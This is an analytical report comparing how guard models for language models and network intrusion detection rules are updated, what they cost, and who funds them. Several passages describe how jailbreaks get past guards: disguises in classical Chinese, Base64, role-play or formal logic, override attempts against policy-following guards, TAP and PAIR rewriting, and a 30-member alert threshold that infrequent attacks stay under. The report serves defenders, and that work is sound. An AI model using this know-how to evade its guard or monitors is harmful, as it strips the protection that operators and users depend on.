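OpenAI says a dedicated classifier may still be better for more complex risks. *BARRED* (2026), which proposes a way to train such classifiers quickly, argues that policy-following guards are less accurate and need much larger models. Shieldstral came within three points of a model several times larger, which weakens the claim about size.

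OpenAI has spent up to 16% of the computing for some recent launches on safety reasoning. Its smaller open guard uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, and fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to the news site TechInformed. Much of its running cost comes from the length of its reasoning. Waibl and colleagues measured about half a second per prompt, or roughly 140 GPU-hours and $210 per million prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B took 0.19 seconds, or about $80 per million. Shieldstral answers with a single token, so it avoids the cost of reasoning.

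### Why a new rule may not stop a disguised attack

An operator can add a rule against gambling to cover a topic missing from the guard's existing rules. But adding a rule against bomb-making doesn't help when the request is in classical Chinese or Base64, because the guard already has that rule and has failed to interpret the text. The operator would have to write a rule about the language or encoding used to disguise the request.

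Such a rule can easily be too broad. A rule to flag every request in classical Chinese would block students of literature, and a rule against role-play would flag harmless role-play, as Sangfor's guard did before its updates. Sangfor fixed this by training the guard on harmless requests in the same disguise as the attacks, so that it learned to tell them apart. An operator can put a few such examples into a policy, but not thousands.

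A guard that reasons at length might follow an instruction to decode the text before judging it, but Shieldstral produces only one token, so it cannot write out the decoded text. There is little direct evidence either way. Mistral AI left jailbreaks out of its test of new policies, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard against jailbreaks only as a chatbot, a use OpenAI does not recommend.

OpenAI's chatbot tests suggest another risk. A policy-following guard is built to follow instructions, so an attacker can put instructions in the text it is judging. In one test, a user's message tried to override the model's standing instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of these attempts, compared with 64% for the model OpenAI built it from. The larger version resisted 73%, compared with 78% for its own base model. These figures may not apply when the model works as a classifier, but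 an operator should test for the problem before relying on a written policy against skilled attackers.

### Adding examples without retraining

*GuardrailAgent* describes a system that updates a searchable library without changing the model's weights. The library stores known jailbreaks, summaries of attack methods from research papers, and answers that successful jailbreaks have produced. The system compares each new prompt with the library, and a language model judges whether the prompt uses a known method. The system can search public sources for new material every week or month. If it misses an attack when checking the prompt but catches it when checking the answer, it adds the prompt to the library.

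With an empty library and no outside material, the system caught 3.3% of attacks. After seeing about 90 attack prompts, it caught 80%. It learned to catch attacks built from fixed templates almost immediately, because each copy closely resembles the last. It did much worse against two automated methods, TAP and PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt. A funded adversary would be more likely to use methods like these than a template from a public forum.

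The system is also expensive. It runs on a commercial model, takes 7 to 10 seconds per prompt, and costs $6,000 to $9,000 per million prompts, enough to pay for at least a dozen updates like Sangfor's. The system also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

The table compares the methods. The costs are estimates based on the prices above, and the times start when somebody has confirmed the threat.

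| Method | Time | Cost of one update | Running cost per million prompts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few examples | Seconds to hours, plus testing | Under $20 in computing, plus staff time | About $80 for an 8B guard | May block harmless prompts in the same style |
| Sangfor's full loop | 16 to 24 hours | $410 to $510 | Probably under $80, since the guard is smaller | Needs 30 examples and a security team |
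| New written rule | Minutes, plus testing | Staff time only | About $210 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard | Weak evidence against disguised requests |
| Larger library of examples | Almost immediate once an example arrives | Close to nothing | $6,000 to $9,000 | Attacks that change with every attempt |

An open project could combine the first two methods by releasing a quick fix on the first day and a fully tested version later. It would still need a person to confirm each threat. Sangfor keeps that step because it makes the training data harder to poison. Weekly self-labelling lacks this protection.

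### Is noticing attacks now the slowest step?

For a well-organised vendor, the time taken to notice an attack now matters more than the time taken to retrain. In the exposure model, suppose an attack stays useful for ten days and an update raises recall from 50% to 90%. If the vendor notices the attack after seven days, 49% of attempts get through with manual retraining, which takes 65 hours, and 41% with Sangfor's automated process, which takes 16. If the vendor notices after one day, those shares fall to 25% and 17%. Noticing six days earlier therefore helps about three times as much as automating the retraining.

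The studies of fast updates mostly leave out this delay. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks afterward. Yang and colleagues tried to automate the search by flagging prompts that lie far from the training data. Their detector found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, a million ordinary prompts would produce about 35,000 false alarms for someone to check.

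The same detector did worse on Sangfor's threats. It flagged only 20% to 60% of the samples for four of them, and it never responded to false claims about territory or to misinformation that risks physical harm, because those prompts look like normal text. Sangfor's own system measures novelty by meaning:

s(x) = average of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))] over the ten nearest training samples x′

Here φ converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean similar things. A high s therefore means a conversation is unlike anything in the training data. The system groups high-scoring conversations and alerts the security team when a group has at least 30 members. An attacker who uses a method 20 times would not set off this alert.

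A guard can also stay vulnerable long after an attack is published. Researchers published LogicBreak, which rewrites harmful requests in formal logic, in May 2025. Sangfor's guard still scored only 71 on it in March 2026, and the company fixed the weakness that spring with its update against mathematical symbols. The update took 16 hours but came about a year after LogicBreak was published. The delay may have done little harm, since attackers may not have used the method against Sangfor's customers until 2026. Still, somebody has to decide that a published attack is worth an update, and a busy team can put that off for months.

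For open guards, the release schedule is an even bigger obstacle. IBM released its last two versions of Granite Guardian eight months apart, and sixteen hours is about 0.3% of that time. Faster retraining therefore makes no difference if the maker holds the updated model until its next release. A written rule is easier to distribute than new weights because it is a short text. Free network detection rules are also short texts, but they can still arrive late.

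An open project without a customer base can still learn of many of the attacks that matter. Sangfor's team learns of new jailbreaks from its own testing, research papers and security forums, as well as from customers. It hears of new categories of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank that finds requests for gambling help in its traffic. With a guard model that follows written policies, the bank could write a rule itself the same day, without waiting for the model's developer.

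Faster updates help least against the most serious misuse. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, because the developer can fix the vulnerability before the damage builds up. If a single answer could cause a disaster, the guard has to catch the attack the first time.

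## Who pays for open intrusion detection?

Security companies pay for much of the best-known free detection software, because they sell products that use the same work. Projects with nothing to sell depend on sponsors, governments or volunteers, and two important ones nearly shut down because they relied on a single funder. AI companies pay for most open guard models, but releasing a model doesn't commit them to updating it. ROOST, the main non-profit in the field, spends its money mostly on other tools.

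| Project | Who pays | What the payer gets | If the payer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort: detection engine and rules | Cisco | An engine for its firewalls, and rule subscriptions | The code stays open, but the main team of rule writers goes |
| ClamAV: antivirus scanner | Cisco | A scanner for its own products | The scanner still runs, but its list of known malware ages |
| Emerging Threats: rules for Snort and Suricata | Proofpoint | Subscriptions to a larger rule set | Anyone may keep the free rules, but volunteers must write new ones |
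| Suricata: detection engine | Member companies of a non-profit foundation | A say in development, and commercial licensing | Other members may cover a lost fee |
| Sigma: rules for searching computer logs | Volunteers, and security companies that employ some of them | Rules that work with many products | The rules remain, but fewer people review new ones |
| OWASP Core Rule Set: rules for web firewalls | Volunteers and corporate sponsors | Protection for their own sites and customers | The rules remain, but fixes come more slowly |

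### Companies that give away part of what they sell

Martin Roesch released Snort in 1998 and founded Sourcefire in 2001 to sell products based on it. The Israeli firewall company Check Point agreed to buy Sourcefire for $225 million in 2005, but dropped the deal the next year during a US national security review. Sourcefire acquired ClamAV in 2007, and Cisco bought Sourcefire for $2.7 billion in 2013. Cisco has paid the main developers of Snort and ClamAV ever since.

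Cisco's own firewalls run Snort, so the company would need new rules even if it gave none away. Paying subscribers get those rules first, and sharing them with everyone else later adds little to the cost. Cisco will therefore probably keep releasing free rules for as long as it sells firewalls that need them.

Emerging Threats began as a community project and later added a paid edition. Volunteers had been sharing its rules for eight years when its founder, Matt Jonkman, launched ET Pro in September 2010. In *ET Pro is now available for Snort and Suricata* (Dark Reading, 2010), the company promised a full-time research team, quality and speed tests for each rule, and 24-hour technical support, all of which volunteers find hard to provide reliably. It also promised to keep the existing rules free.

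The security company Proofpoint bought Emerging Threats in 2015 and still publishes both the free and paid rule sets. Emerging Threats' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how staff choose the set for a new rule. Rules based on Proofpoint's own research, such as running malware in a test environment or watching its network of sensors, go into the paid set. The free set gets rules that users contribute and rules that Proofpoint's staff write from research the community has shared. If a user submits a rule for an attack that only the paid set covers, Proofpoint may move its own rule to the free set.

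Proofpoint's paid work therefore helps free users against attacks that someone outside the company has already described. A funded adversary who keeps a method out of public view may face a rule for it only at sites that pay. Those sites pay per sensor, meaning each physical or virtual machine that runs the detection engine, so a company running Suricata on five servers needs five licences. Proofpoint earns more from the rules as more customers use them.

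Some of that income pays for maintaining old rules. When staff write a rule, they can set it for review after 30, 60 or 90 days. The reviewer then makes it permanent, sets a new review date or switches it off. Rules that detect attacks on known software flaws are exempt and are rarely retired. If Proofpoint stopped maintaining the free rules, their BSD licence would let anyone continue them, but the new maintainers would have to review old rules as well as write new ones.

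### Foundations and volunteers

The Open Information Security Foundation, a US non-profit, develops Suricata. The US Department of Homeland Security provided early funding, and companies that build products on Suricata now support the foundation as members, so it can lose one member without losing most of its income. But Suricata detects little without rules, and many users get theirs from Emerging Threats, which Proofpoint owns. Those users depend on Proofpoint for much of what Suricata detects, even though they don't depend on any one vendor for the software itself.

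Sigma and the OWASP Core Rule Set need less money because their main product is text. Florian Roth and Thomas Patzke started Sigma as a common format for log-searching rules, which software translates into the query languages of different security products. Contributors can write and review such rules on their own computers, often during working hours at a security company. The projects don't need to rent a data centre, so losing a sponsor does not close them. But no contributor has to respond when a serious attack appears outside working hours.

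Volunteers can also take over software that a company no longer wants to maintain. The security firm Trustwave announced in 2021 that it would end support for ModSecurity, the web firewall engine for which the Core Rule Set was originally written. In January 2024, it handed the engine to OWASP, the non-profit that hosts the rule set. The code survived because Trustwave gave almost three years' notice and OWASP, which had an obvious interest in the engine, was willing to take it over.

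### How Shadowserver lost its main sponsor

Shadowserver is a non-profit that scans the internet for infected and badly configured machines and sends free daily reports to the people who run them. In a public appeal in March 2020, it said it was serving 107 national computer emergency teams and more than 4,600 network owners, using 1,340 servers in a California data centre. Its US operation had come to depend on Cisco over the years, and it had three months' notice that this support would end.

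At the end of February 2020, Cisco told Shadowserver that it could no longer be the primary funder. Four of the seven donated technical staff in the United States left immediately, and the other three were due to leave on 26 May. Shadowserver also had to move its servers out of the data centre by that date, but it had too little cash in reserve to do so.

Shadowserver needed $2.1 million. Donors had to commit $400,000 of this by 31 March to pay for the move. The other $1.7 million would cover salaries, hosting and other basic costs in the United States until the end of the year. Cisco would not tell Krebs on Security (2020), a security news site, why it had withdrawn its sponsorship, but said it supported turning Shadowserver into an alliance with many funders. Shadowserver had recognised the danger of relying on one sponsor and was working on that plan in February, but Cisco withdrew before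 Shadowserver could carry it out.

Because of the pandemic lockdown in Silicon Valley, Shadowserver could stay in the old data centre until 31 August, according to its *News & Insights*. The Internet Society, another non-profit, gave $400,000, enough to cover the expected cost of the move. Shadowserver announced that gift on 27 May, one day after the original deadline. The security company Trend Micro promised $600,000 over three years, and the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX also donated. The servers moved in August, with a planned break of about four days in the daily reports.

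Shadowserver's *Fundraising Update* (2020) reported that a $500,000 gift from the antivirus company Avast completed the $2.1 million on 8 September. Avast was already exchanging malware samples with Shadowserver, so it had a commercial interest in the service continuing. Counting only the first year of Trend Micro's pledge, three organisations supplied $1.1 million, just over half the total. Even with this money, Shadowserver expected to run only a "bare bones" operation for the rest of the year.

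Shadowserver raised the money, but it took more than six months, about twice as long as the notice it had received. A separate European arm had its own funding from the European Commission, national response teams and banks, but Shadowserver expected the loss of the US data centre to harm that work eventually. A service with several funders is still not resilient if only one of them pays for an essential part.

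### Shadowserver's finances since the crisis

Shadowserver launched its alliance on 4 October 2022, according to Shadowserver's *Become a Partner*. The reports stay free, and partners pay for extras such as influence over what Shadowserver scans for, direct contact with its staff and early news of attacks. In the price list Shadowserver (2026) published in July, membership starts at $10,000 for the lowest level and $250,000 for the highest.

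The alliance has not solved Shadowserver's funding problem. Shadowserver's *Alliance Funding Flyer 2025* (2025) puts operating costs at $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year, and describes finding steady funding as a major challenge. The number of organisations receiving reports had roughly doubled since 2020, to more than 9,000, but fewer than 1% of them gave any money. An equal split among 9,000 recipients would have been about $530 each a year. Covering the budget from minimum fees would take 20 partners at the top level or 480 at the bottom.

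Most recipients have little reason to pay, because they get Shadowserver's reports either way. Shadowserver found that some organisations willing to donate had trouble doing so internationally, so in August 2020 it began offering them optional invoices. The publisher of an open guard model would have difficulty invoicing its users, since it often does not know who is running the model.

Some governments and non-profits now want to pool the money. The World Economic Forum's *Closing the cyber equity gap* (2026) describes the Common Good Cyber Fund. A coalition of non-profits launched it with the Internet Society, and the G7 leaders back it. Governments and companies would pay into one fund, and security non-profits would spend less time seeking separate grants. This could make losing any one sponsor less damaging, provided the fund attracts enough sponsors.

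### The 2025 scare over the CVE list

Government funding can also stop at short notice. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. Rule writers use these numbers to show which flaw a detection rule covers. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs the programme under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

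On 15 April 2025, a MITRE vice-president warned in a letter that MITRE's CVE program contract was about to expire and that the government apparently did not intend to renew it. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* gave the contract's value as $57.8 million and its expiry date as 16 April. If it had lapsed, MITRE would have stopped adding flaws to the CVE list and the website would eventually have closed, though old records would have stayed on the code-sharing site GitHub.

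That evening, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it until 16 March 2026, ending the emergency after about a day. By then, several members of the programme's board had announced a CVE Foundation so that the list would no longer depend on a single government sponsor. They had been planning the foundation for a year. Shadowserver had similarly been planning its alliance before Cisco withdrew.

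The second deadline passed without disruption. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and the board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, understood that the programme used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget but now had guaranteed funding. The amount is secret, and MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, so the programme's advisers cannot check how long the money will last.

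The scare also led others to prepare substitutes. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was developing its own system for identifying flaws, which has since launched, and the company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the official supply stopped. These efforts reduce dependence on one contract, but with several competing lists, defenders could be unsure whether two records describe the same flaw.

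Congress has considered making the US government's role permanent by writing it into law through the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*. CISA officials were wary of the details, and by August they were warning against rules that would make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

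Both crises ended well partly because so many organisations relied on the services and noticed the threat in time. A small rule project that loses its only paid maintainer rarely makes the news, so these two cases probably make rescue look more likely than it is.

### What AI companies get from open guards

AI companies pay to train most of the main open guards and release the weights for free. Like Cisco, they give away technology related to something they need anyway. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-safeguard. A free guard can make a company's main models easier to adopt and improve its reputation for safety.

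These benefits come mostly at the time of release. A customer who pays for Emerging Threats' rules can cancel if they become stale, which gives Proofpoint a reason to update them every working day. The developer of a free guard doesn't have this incentive, because its users have no subscription to cancel. IBM has more of a commercial reason to keep updating its guard, because it sells AI software to businesses, and its updates have been the most regular.

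Proofpoint also publishes a rule for what goes into its free edition. OpenAI improves its internal safeguards as it finds new attacks but has made no comparable arrangement for passing those improvements on to gpt-oss-safeguard. Without new releases, the open model is likely to fall further behind OpenAI's internal safeguards.

Depending on a company's safety tool can be risky even for a paying customer. In 2018, Twitter bought Smyte, a firm that screened content for other websites, and cut off its clients 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025). The chat service Discord, one of those clients, had to build its own system. Open weights prevent such a sudden loss because the operator keeps its copy whatever the maker does.

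### What ROOST pays for

Discord's experience with Smyte helped persuade it to support ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported that ROOST had raised more than $27 million, while *Launching ROOST*, by its founding president, François, put the figure at $28 million. The founding companies were Google, OpenAI, Discord and the games company Roblox. The other founding partners were philanthropic, including the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and organisations linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

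François stressed that ROOST is not a corporate membership organisation. This makes it less beholden to the companies whose models it promotes, but also leaves it without the regular membership fees that support Suricata. If ROOST spent $4.8 million a year, as Shadowserver does, $27 million would last until about autumn 2030.

The money goes mainly to software for people who moderate online services. ROOST's two main tools are Osprey and Coop. Osprey, which Discord donated, lets analysts write rules that search a stream of user activity for abuse. Coop, which ROOST bought from a company called Cove, organises the posts that human moderators need to review and helps them report child sexual abuse material. Both had working releases by mid-2026, and ROOST reports that Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day at services such as Bluesky.

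These tools could help an operator act on a guard's verdicts. Coop, for example, can call an outside AI model and send flagged material to a moderator. A small service could use it to collect the false alarms and missed attacks that a guard's developers need. Neither tool, however, makes the guard better at detecting attacks.

ROOST's plans for detection have narrowed. When ROOST launched, Platformer reported that building classifiers would be one of the organisation's three main areas of work. By May 2026, ROOST had written in its roadmap, "We are not creating new detection capabilities ourselves." It would instead help others use and compare existing models. More than a year after raising the money, it had not hired any full-time engineers for its development team and was relying on community contributions.

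ROOST does its work on guards through the ROOST Model Community, launched alongside gpt-oss-safeguard in autumn 2025. Members share test data and written policies, compare the accuracy and cost of different models, and attend sessions where they can report problems to the developers. The community added Mistral AI's Shieldstral, several Roblox models and Musubi's PolicyLM in 2026. It gives small operators a practical way to choose a guard and learn to write a policy for it. Developers get useful reports from the community, but each developer still decides whether to retrain its model.

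ROOST has since moved a little closer to building detectors. On 2 June 2026, it announced a partnership with Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, to develop open guardrails, starting with the safety of young people. The partners later presented a small guard for suicide prevention. This guard is valuable for chatbots that teenagers use, but it addresses users at risk rather than attackers trying to get past a guard.

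### Who would maintain a released guard?

ROOST's plans do not commit anyone to maintaining a particular guard. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* promises that gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This protects access to the version OpenAI released, but does not promise a better one. Four of the six main guards are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides them "as is", so their makers owe users no fixes. If a guard were abandoned, the old version would still be available but nobody would add to it, as would have happened to the CVE list if MITRE's contract had lapsed.

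ROOST might be willing to help. François (2025) wrote in *ROOST in Review* that ROOST had revived "orphaned but critical projects" during its first year and was prepared to help organisations maintain tools they had released. That help would depend on a tool's maker or somebody else asking for it, and on ROOST finding the staff.

ROOST could afford this. At the illustrative wage of $150 an hour, keeping one person on duty around the clock for a year would cost about $1.3 million, and ninety updates like Sangfor's would add at most $46,000. The total is a little over a quarter of Shadowserver's annual budget, and ROOST's $27 million would cover it for about 20 years if ROOST spent nothing on its other work. The estimate leaves out paying testers and collecting the initial training data, which could easily double the cost in the first few years.

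A new maintainer would also need more than money. Someone who takes over Emerging Threats' free rules can read them all and write new ones in the same format, but a guard model's new maintainer would get its weights and not necessarily its training examples. Without those examples, they could not retrain the guard from its base model, as Sangfor does. They could still fine-tune the released weights on new attacks, but they would have to build new tests to find out what the fine-tuning had made the guard worse at.

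## How late do free detection rules arrive?

Free rules for network intrusion detection can arrive on the same day as paid ones, 30 days later or never, depending on the publisher. Rule writers often need only a few days to produce a rule once a serious flaw is public. A 30-day licence delay then leaves free users without the rule in the weeks when attackers are most likely to get past their defences.

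### Who gets a rule, and when

Snort and Emerging Threats both offer paid and free rules, but they divide them differently.

| Rule set | Who can use it | When new rules arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Snort Subscriber | Customers who pay per sensor | At release |
| Snort Registered | Anyone who signs up and accepts the licence | 30 days after release |
| Snort Community | Anyone | At release, but only for rules in this set |
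| Emerging Threats Pro | Customers who pay per sensor | At release |
| Emerging Threats Open | Anyone | At release, but only for rules in this set |

Snort (2014) said that users submit the rules in its community set and that its staff test and approve them. The terms have changed little since. Chapman (2022), in *Difference community/subscription rules*, quoted the same three levels from Snort's website.

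The 30-day delay dates from 2 January 2007. Sourcefire, which then owned Snort, announced it on the Snort mailing list, citing contracts with key partners. At first the delay applied to fixes as well as new rules. Esler (2013), writing for Sourcefire in *Persistent problems with rule updates for Registerd Users*, explained that the free package was the subscriber package from 30 days earlier. If it contained a faulty rule, registered users waited another 30 days for the fix. Under the 2014 terms, changes to rules more than 30 days old go out with every release.

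In August 2015, Snort began permanently withholding some rules, labelled "ruleset limited", from free users. The vast majority of its rules would still become free after 30 days, according to Snort (2015). A notice on the Snort website attributes the change to a new source of rule content. Cisco's licence forbids subscribers from sharing the limited rules at all, or any other new rule before its 30 days are over.

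Emerging Threats decides which rules go into its open set by where the research came from, not by the rules' age. A widely exploited flaw usually has public descriptions or exploit code, so staff can use these to write a rule and add it to the open set at once. In Emerging Threats' *Detection Exercise*, a rule writer describes creating rules for flaws in a D-Link router after a colleague sent a link to exploit code on GitHub.

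Public detection rules can appear within days of a flaw's disclosure. On 3 December 2025, researchers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on many web servers without logging in. Within five days, intruders were active on vulnerable servers. *RULEAUTOPILOT* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that defenders circulated a recording of the attack traffic, along with Suricata and Snort rules made from it, in the same five days.

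### How long rules take to write

Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, tracked the rule changes announced on the Emerging Threats mailing list from 30 December 2007 to 6 September 2016. They searched 40,884 rules for CVE numbers and matched 176 published flaws. Many rules came out on the day the flaw entered the US National Vulnerability Database, but a significant share came out two weeks or more later. Many others came out before the flaw was entered, often by a day and sometimes by more than a month, because the rule writers had other sources of information.

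The study leaves out flaws that never got a rule, so it makes coverage look better than it was. The database can also lag behind public knowledge of a flaw, so a rule that seems early may have followed public discussion.

Katz and Livshits also describe a fast repair. In April 2016, a user reported that a rule for suspicious file servers kept raising false alarms on port 110, which email programs use. Within two days, the maintainers had replied and added the port to the rule's exceptions.

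For *The CVE Wayback Machine* (2023), Pauley, Barford and McDaniel recorded traffic sent to about 5 million internet addresses on Amazon's cloud service for two years, until March 2023. They then ran Snort's detection rules over the recordings, including traffic from before each rule existed, and found attacks on 63 newly published flaws.

Snort's subscriber rule was ready before the first recorded attack for 56% of the flaws. Only eight flaws (13%) had a rule before they became public, and a Cisco affiliate had discovered five of those. Cisco's rule writers therefore mostly start at the same time as everyone else, including attackers. Pauley and colleagues estimate that the 56% would have risen to about 65% if software makers had warned Cisco early enough for every rule written within 30 days of a flaw's publication to be ready on publication day.

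Their dates for individual flaws let us calculate the effect of the licence delay. For 34 flaws published between April and early December 2021, the median subscriber rule came 26 days after publication. Registered users get rules 30 days later than subscribers, so their median wait would have been 56 days. The subscriber rule came before the first recorded attack for 20 of the 34 flaws. The delayed rule would still have come before it for 18, because many attacks began months after publication.

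The delay matters much more when attackers move quickly. They exploited five of the 34 flaws within a week of publication. Subscribers got the rule one to two days after the first attack in four of these cases, and about 13 days after it in the fifth. Registered users would have got the same rules 31 to 43 days after the first attack.

Across all 63 flaws, 95% of the 146,000 recorded attacks came after subscribers could get the relevant rule. This figure assumes that subscribers installed each rule immediately, and it includes attacks on flaws that had been public for months or years. Half of the attacks that no rule yet covered came before the flaw was published or within 30 days afterwards. Pauley and colleagues conclude that the licence delay drastically reduces the protection that non-paying users get.

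The first rule for a flaw may also be incomplete. In December 2021, Cisco published rules for Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, nine hours after disclosure. Attackers then disguised the text that triggered the flaw, much as people reword jailbreaks. Cisco released more rules after 17 hours, 39 hours, three and a half days and 90 days. A defender with only the first set would have missed some later variants.

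Rules for searching computer logs seem to take longer. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 flaws disclosed from 2019 to 2025. Only 37 got a rule in the published collections from Sigma, Elastic and Splunk. For 33 of these, working exploit code was public a median of 22 days before the first rule. The sample included only flaws with public exploit code, so the gap may differ for other flaws.

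### How soon attackers start

Estimates of the time from disclosure to exploitation differ by hundreds of days, mainly because researchers date exploitation differently. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigating break-ins during 2025. It puts the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch or public disclosure. A few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could pull the average below zero, even if most exploitation began after disclosure.

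*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports an even steeper change. In European data, the mean time to exploitation fell from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to five days for those published in 2026. The 2026 figure is about three hours if measured to the first public exploit instead. Much of this fall comes from the method, because the data end on 1 July 2026. A flaw published in 2026 can have a delay of six months at most, while one from 2018 can have a delay of eight years.

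Counts of exploited flaws avoid part of this problem. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Rule writers therefore had more flaws to cover, but the counts don't measure how much time they had for each.

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) report a far longer delay. They collected public evidence on 3,758 exploited flaws and excluded dates on which a catalogue had added a large batch at once. For 2,389 flaws, the first evidence of exploitation came after disclosure, with a median delay of 298 days, although a quarter of the delays were 28 days or less. For only 69 flaws did it come before disclosure. These figures overstate the delay, because nearly two thirds of all the exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the flaw. The attacks had begun earlier, often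 years earlier for flaws added in batches.

The table puts rules and attacks on one timeline. Its rows come from different sets of flaws, so the order is only rough.

| Days after disclosure | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | Average first exploitation in Mandiant's 2025 investigations | Positive Technologies |
| 0 | Many Emerging Threats rules appear | Katz and Livshits |
| 12 | Median public exploit for serious flaws that attackers are known to have used | Shoaib and colleagues |
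| 26 | Median Snort rule reaches subscribers | Calculated from Pauley and colleagues |
| 56 | The same rule reaches registered users | The same dates plus 30 days |
| 298 | Median first evidence of exploitation, where it follows disclosure | Bonhomme and Dulaunoy |

A funded adversary belongs near the top of the table because it can pay for its own exploit and doesn't have to wait for public code. Less skilled attackers wait for public code, but they still have a working exploit about six weeks before a registered Snort user gets the typical rule.

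### Writing, licence and installation

Installation is usually the shortest of the three delays. Security Onion, a free network monitoring system, downloads new rules every day and copies them to its sensors within 15 minutes, according to its *Managing Rules*. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied a company that monitors hundreds of networks. The company put purchased rules straight into use, assuming the vendor had already checked them, but tested many of its own rules first.

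Emerging Threats ships some rules switched off because they run slowly or could cause false alarms, so those rules detect nothing until the operator turns them on.

Publishers also add a delay between finishing a rule and releasing it. Snort releases rules at least twice a week, on Tuesdays and Thursdays, so a rule that just misses Thursday's release could wait five days. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) describes the same delay in tools that check whether a computer runs a vulnerable version of a program. Software can produce these checks automatically, but vendors take hours to days to package and test them before release.

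The exposure model shows how much each delay matters. Suppose staff release a rule two days after the first attack, installation takes one more day, and the rule catches 90% of attempts once installed and none before. The last two columns give the share of attempts that get through if the attack stays useful for 10 or 90 days.

| User | Total delay | 10-day attack | 90-day attack |
|---|---|---|---|
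| Snort subscriber, or anyone if the rule is in a free set at release | 3 days | 37% | 13% |
| Snort registered user | 33 days | 100% | 43% |
| Free user, if the rule stays in a paid set | No limit | 100% | 100% |

For the registered user, installing rules instantly would reduce the 43% by only about one percentage point, and writing them instantly would reduce it by about two. Removing the licence delay would reduce it by 30 points. If attackers start a week before anyone notices, even subscribers get no protection from the ten-day attack, and the shares for the 90-day attack rise to 20% for subscribers and 50% for registered users.

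An open guard project could raise money as Snort does, by giving paying users each update 30 days early. But free users would then get the update too late to stop a jailbreak that stays useful for only ten days. Splitting rules between free and paying users the way Emerging Threats does would be safer for free users, at least against jailbreaks that outsiders have reported.

### Rules written by machine

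Ur Rehman and colleagues built RuleAutoPilot to speed up rule writing. It starts from a recording of a piece of malware's network traffic, with no human description of the threat. Software first removes traffic that ordinary programs also produce. A language model then writes Suricata rules for what remains. Each rule must load in Suricata, raise an alert on the malware recording and raise none on harmless recordings. If a rule fails, the system tries up to three times to repair it.

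The researchers tested the system on 1,296 malware recordings from 192 families, using the Emerging Threats open set as the answer key. The F1 score measures how well the machine-written rules flag the same connections as the human-written ones. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the system scored 54, up from 44 before the checks and repairs. Testing on harmless traffic barely changed the score, but it cut the share of harmless recordings with a false alarm from 0.128% to 0.006%.

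On a sample of 200 recordings, RuleAutoPilot scored 52 with gpt-oss-120b and 66 with a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 62 with the same model but flagged about 11 connections for every one that the human-written rules flagged, compared with 1.5 for RuleAutoPilot. RuleAutoPilot used about 31,000 tokens per recording, which would cost about 31 cents at the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier.

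A score of 54 is hard to interpret because it measures agreement with Emerging Threats rather than protection. A machine-written rule loses points if it detects the malware by a different but equally valid feature, and it can never score higher than the human rule. Performance on other samples of the same malware family is a fairer measure of quality. On those samples, the machine-written rules scored 67 and the human-written rules 75.

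However, the system failed outright on 306 recordings, almost a quarter, producing either no valid rule or only rules that missed every relevant connection. It scored 61 on mostly unencrypted traffic but 36 on mostly encrypted traffic. Every recording in the test already triggered at least one Emerging Threats rule, so the results don't show how the system would do on malware that human rule writers had missed. Ur Rehman and colleagues did not test it against attackers who change their traffic to avoid its rules.

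Encore, a system by Shoaib and colleagues, starts from public exploit code instead. It analyzes the code without running it to predict what traces the attack would leave in a server's logs. Its rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws. For 12 of those flaws, the rules matched the attack's content or its effects on the server, and raised no alerts on 27,081 harmless requests. For the other 31, they matched only requests to the vulnerable part of the program, which an analyst would still have to check. Encore could have closed most of the 22-day gap between exploit code and the first rule. But it needs a public exploit written in Python, and a funded adversary has no reason to publish one.

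## How much do community rules and threat feeds catch?

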